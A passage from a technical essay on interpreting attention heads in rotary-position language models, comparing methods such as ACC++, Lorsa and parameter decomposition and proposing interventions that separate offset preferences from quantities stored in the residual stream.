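Measuring effects after the softmax does help with positional causes. ACC++ calculates each query-side candidate's contribution to the score of every earlier token. In the two-pair toy head, those contributions would rise and fall along the text as in the table above, and the method would correctly find that removing the constant part destroys the attention pattern. But it would attribute the effect to whichever earlier components wrote the constant part into the stream. The preference for offset 1 comes from the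 angles between W_Q, W_K and the rotation, not from those components. To show that the offset was responsible, one would still have to change R(i) or R(j) while holding the stream vectors fixed.

The change of vectors also makes a signal harder to interpret, because a fixed direction in the space of x̃ corresponds to a different direction in the residual stream at each position. Suppose two of the singular directions span a rotary pair that turns by one radian per token. A constant stream vector that lies entirely along one of them at some position lies almost entirely along the other within two tokens. The same signal at two positions may therefore come from different stream contents. Pairs that turn slowly avoid most of this problem over short distances.

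Franco and colleagues had a language model describe tens of thousands of signals and tested whether the descriptions fit. By their criterion, 63% of signals are interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The lower percentages in the two rotary models are consistent with rotation mixing up the signals, but the comparison cannot show that rotation is the reason, because the three models also differ in size, training data and architecture. Grouping the signals by how fast their rotary pairs turn would be a fairer test.

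### Decomposing the attention layer itself

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce Lorsa, which replaces a whole attention layer with thousands of small heads, much as a transcoder replaces an MLP. Each head writes along a single direction, and only a few are active at each token. They are trained so that their summed output matches the original layer's. The researchers trained Lorsa on two rotary models, Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama, each layer has about 32,000 small heads in place of 32 ordinary ones, and 128 are active at a time.

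Lorsa applies the original model's rotation to its own queries and keys, so it can reproduce an offset preference. Some of its small heads perform tasks such as detecting that the previous token is "make". Lorsa simplifies the output, but in the Llama version the queries and keys keep their full 128 dimensions, and groups of 128 small heads share them. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) notes in a comparison of such methods that explaining why a head attends where it does remains as complicated as before.

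He et al. tried smaller queries and keys, and performance dropped sharply once they had fewer dimensions than in the original head. They suggest that a unit of attention may need many dimensions because it has to match many features, as an induction head does. Rotation could also be a reason, since a single rotary pair takes two dimensions, the toy head needs four for a rough preference for the previous token, and a sharp preference in a long text needs more. Repeating the experiment on GPT-2, which doesn't use rotary encodings, would help distinguish these explanations.

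Parameter decomposition deals with rotation more directly. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter rotary language model into simple pieces. Each piece of W_Q reads one direction v_c from the residual stream and writes one direction u_c into the queries, and the pieces of W_K do the same for the keys. Training favours pieces that can be removed, in any combination, from inputs where they are not needed. About 10,000 pieces remain in use, and an average of 205 are needed at each token.

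For one query piece c and one key piece c′, the contribution to the score is

(v_c · x_i)(v_c′ · x_j) · u_c^T R(−δ) u_c′

The first two factors depend on the tokens, and the last depends on the offset. Braun and colleagues plot a version of the last factor against the offset for each pair of pieces and each head, which gives a kind of curve that is missing from a feature list.

In the model's second layer, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. The researchers traced this to a query piece that matters on 96.7% of tokens and a key piece that matters on 99.8%. These two pieces interact most strongly at short offsets and weakly or negatively at longer ones. When the researchers removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, whereas removing other query pieces changed little. Subtracting only this pair's contribution from the scores also eliminated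 attention to recent tokens in every head that had much of it.

This is a real counterpart to the toy head. A near-constant query part and a near-constant key part produce previous-token attention through the rotation. The pair operates in several heads at once, so analyzing one head at a time would reveal only part of it.

The ablation is less decisive than it looks, because the query piece is also the largest in its matrix, and removing it would disturb the layer more than removing any other piece. Keeping the piece and shifting only the offset in R would be a better control. The decomposition is also approximate, since the model's loss rises from 2.71 to 2.95 when it uses only the pieces that pass an importance threshold.

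The same query piece also works with a second key piece, which responds mainly to punctuation and line breaks and matters on 16% of tokens. In several heads, this combination is strongest at longer offsets. The query piece is thus part of two rules, roughly "attend to the last few tokens" and "attend to punctuation further back", which differ in the key piece and its curve. Another pair connects forms of "to be" with an earlier "it", as in "it is". This pair stays strong over quite long distances, so a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. A list of contents would describe the match correctly but would not show that the curve falls too slowly to exclude such cases.

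### Offset preferences and stored quantities

The offset preference of these heads lies in their weights and the rotation, not in the residual stream, so no dictionary trained on the stream can have a feature for it. Other positional causes are quantities that the model calculates and stores in the stream, where features can represent them. Examples are the context-position features in Gemma 2 and whatever produces the leakage of absolute position that Ruscio and colleagues measured in attention scores.

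Claude 3.5 Haiku provides a clear example of a stored quantity. To continue text with fixed-width lines, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains. In 2025, Gurnee and others at Anthropic described the heads involved. Luger and colleagues later re-examined one of them. At a line break, this head attends to the previous line break and computes the width of the line between them, with help from heads in the preceding layer that count characters.

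Rotation encodes distance in tokens, so it cannot supply the character count. A line of 60 characters may consist of ten long tokens or twenty-five short ones. The model has to add up the token lengths and write the total into the residual stream, where its character-count features represent it. Neither Luger and colleagues nor Kamath and colleagues state which position encoding the model uses, so the circuit is an example of a stored quantity but not evidence about rotary models in particular.

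The head also does two unrelated things. It attends from the later part of a long word to an earlier part, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". It also attends from the second part of a year to the first, because the model splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776". For the years, QK attribution finds a query feature for the three-digit token and a key feature for "1". These features identify the right kind of token, but a text may contain several "1" tokens. Something else has to favour the adjacent one, whether an offset preference or a stored feature that marks which tokens are adjacent.

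The feature pairs also suggested that the behaviour covers all years from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried successive years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. A list of feature pairs for one example does not show how the head behaves on others. The same is true of distance, and testing successive offsets would show where a preference begins and ends.

An offset preference can also produce information that features represent later in the network. In induction, once a previous-token head has copied "Aunt" onto the next token, features can represent "the previous token was Aunt". QK attribution for the induction head shows this feature with a readable label, but for the previous-token head it may show little more than a bias. Explaining the whole behaviour therefore requires the offset curve for the previous-token head and the features for the induction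 head.

Three interventions on a single head would help distinguish the two causes:

| Intervention | Head prefers an offset | Head reads a stored quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Change the offset in the rotation, keep the stream vectors | Attention shifts | Little change if slow pairs carry the match |
| Swap the stream vectors of two earlier tokens, keep the rotation | Attention stays at the same place | Attention follows the vector |
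| Remove the quantity's feature from the query or key | No change | Attention shifts |

The first is least ambiguous for fast pairs. A small shift has little effect on slow pairs, so they require large shifts. The third depends on the dictionary, since a quantity left in the dictionary's error has no feature to remove. Many heads will show a mixture, because every feature pair in a rotary model has an offset curve, including pairs that represent stored quantities.

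The line-width head could be such a mixture. A text usually contains many line breaks, and the head has to find the most recent one, which it can't do just by matching one line break with another. If the model is rotary, a slow pair could favour the nearest line break, as in the proof by Urrutia and colleagues, or the head could use the stored character count. Replacing a line's short tokens with fewer long ones would help show which of the two the head depends on, because it changes the distance in tokens but not the number of characters.
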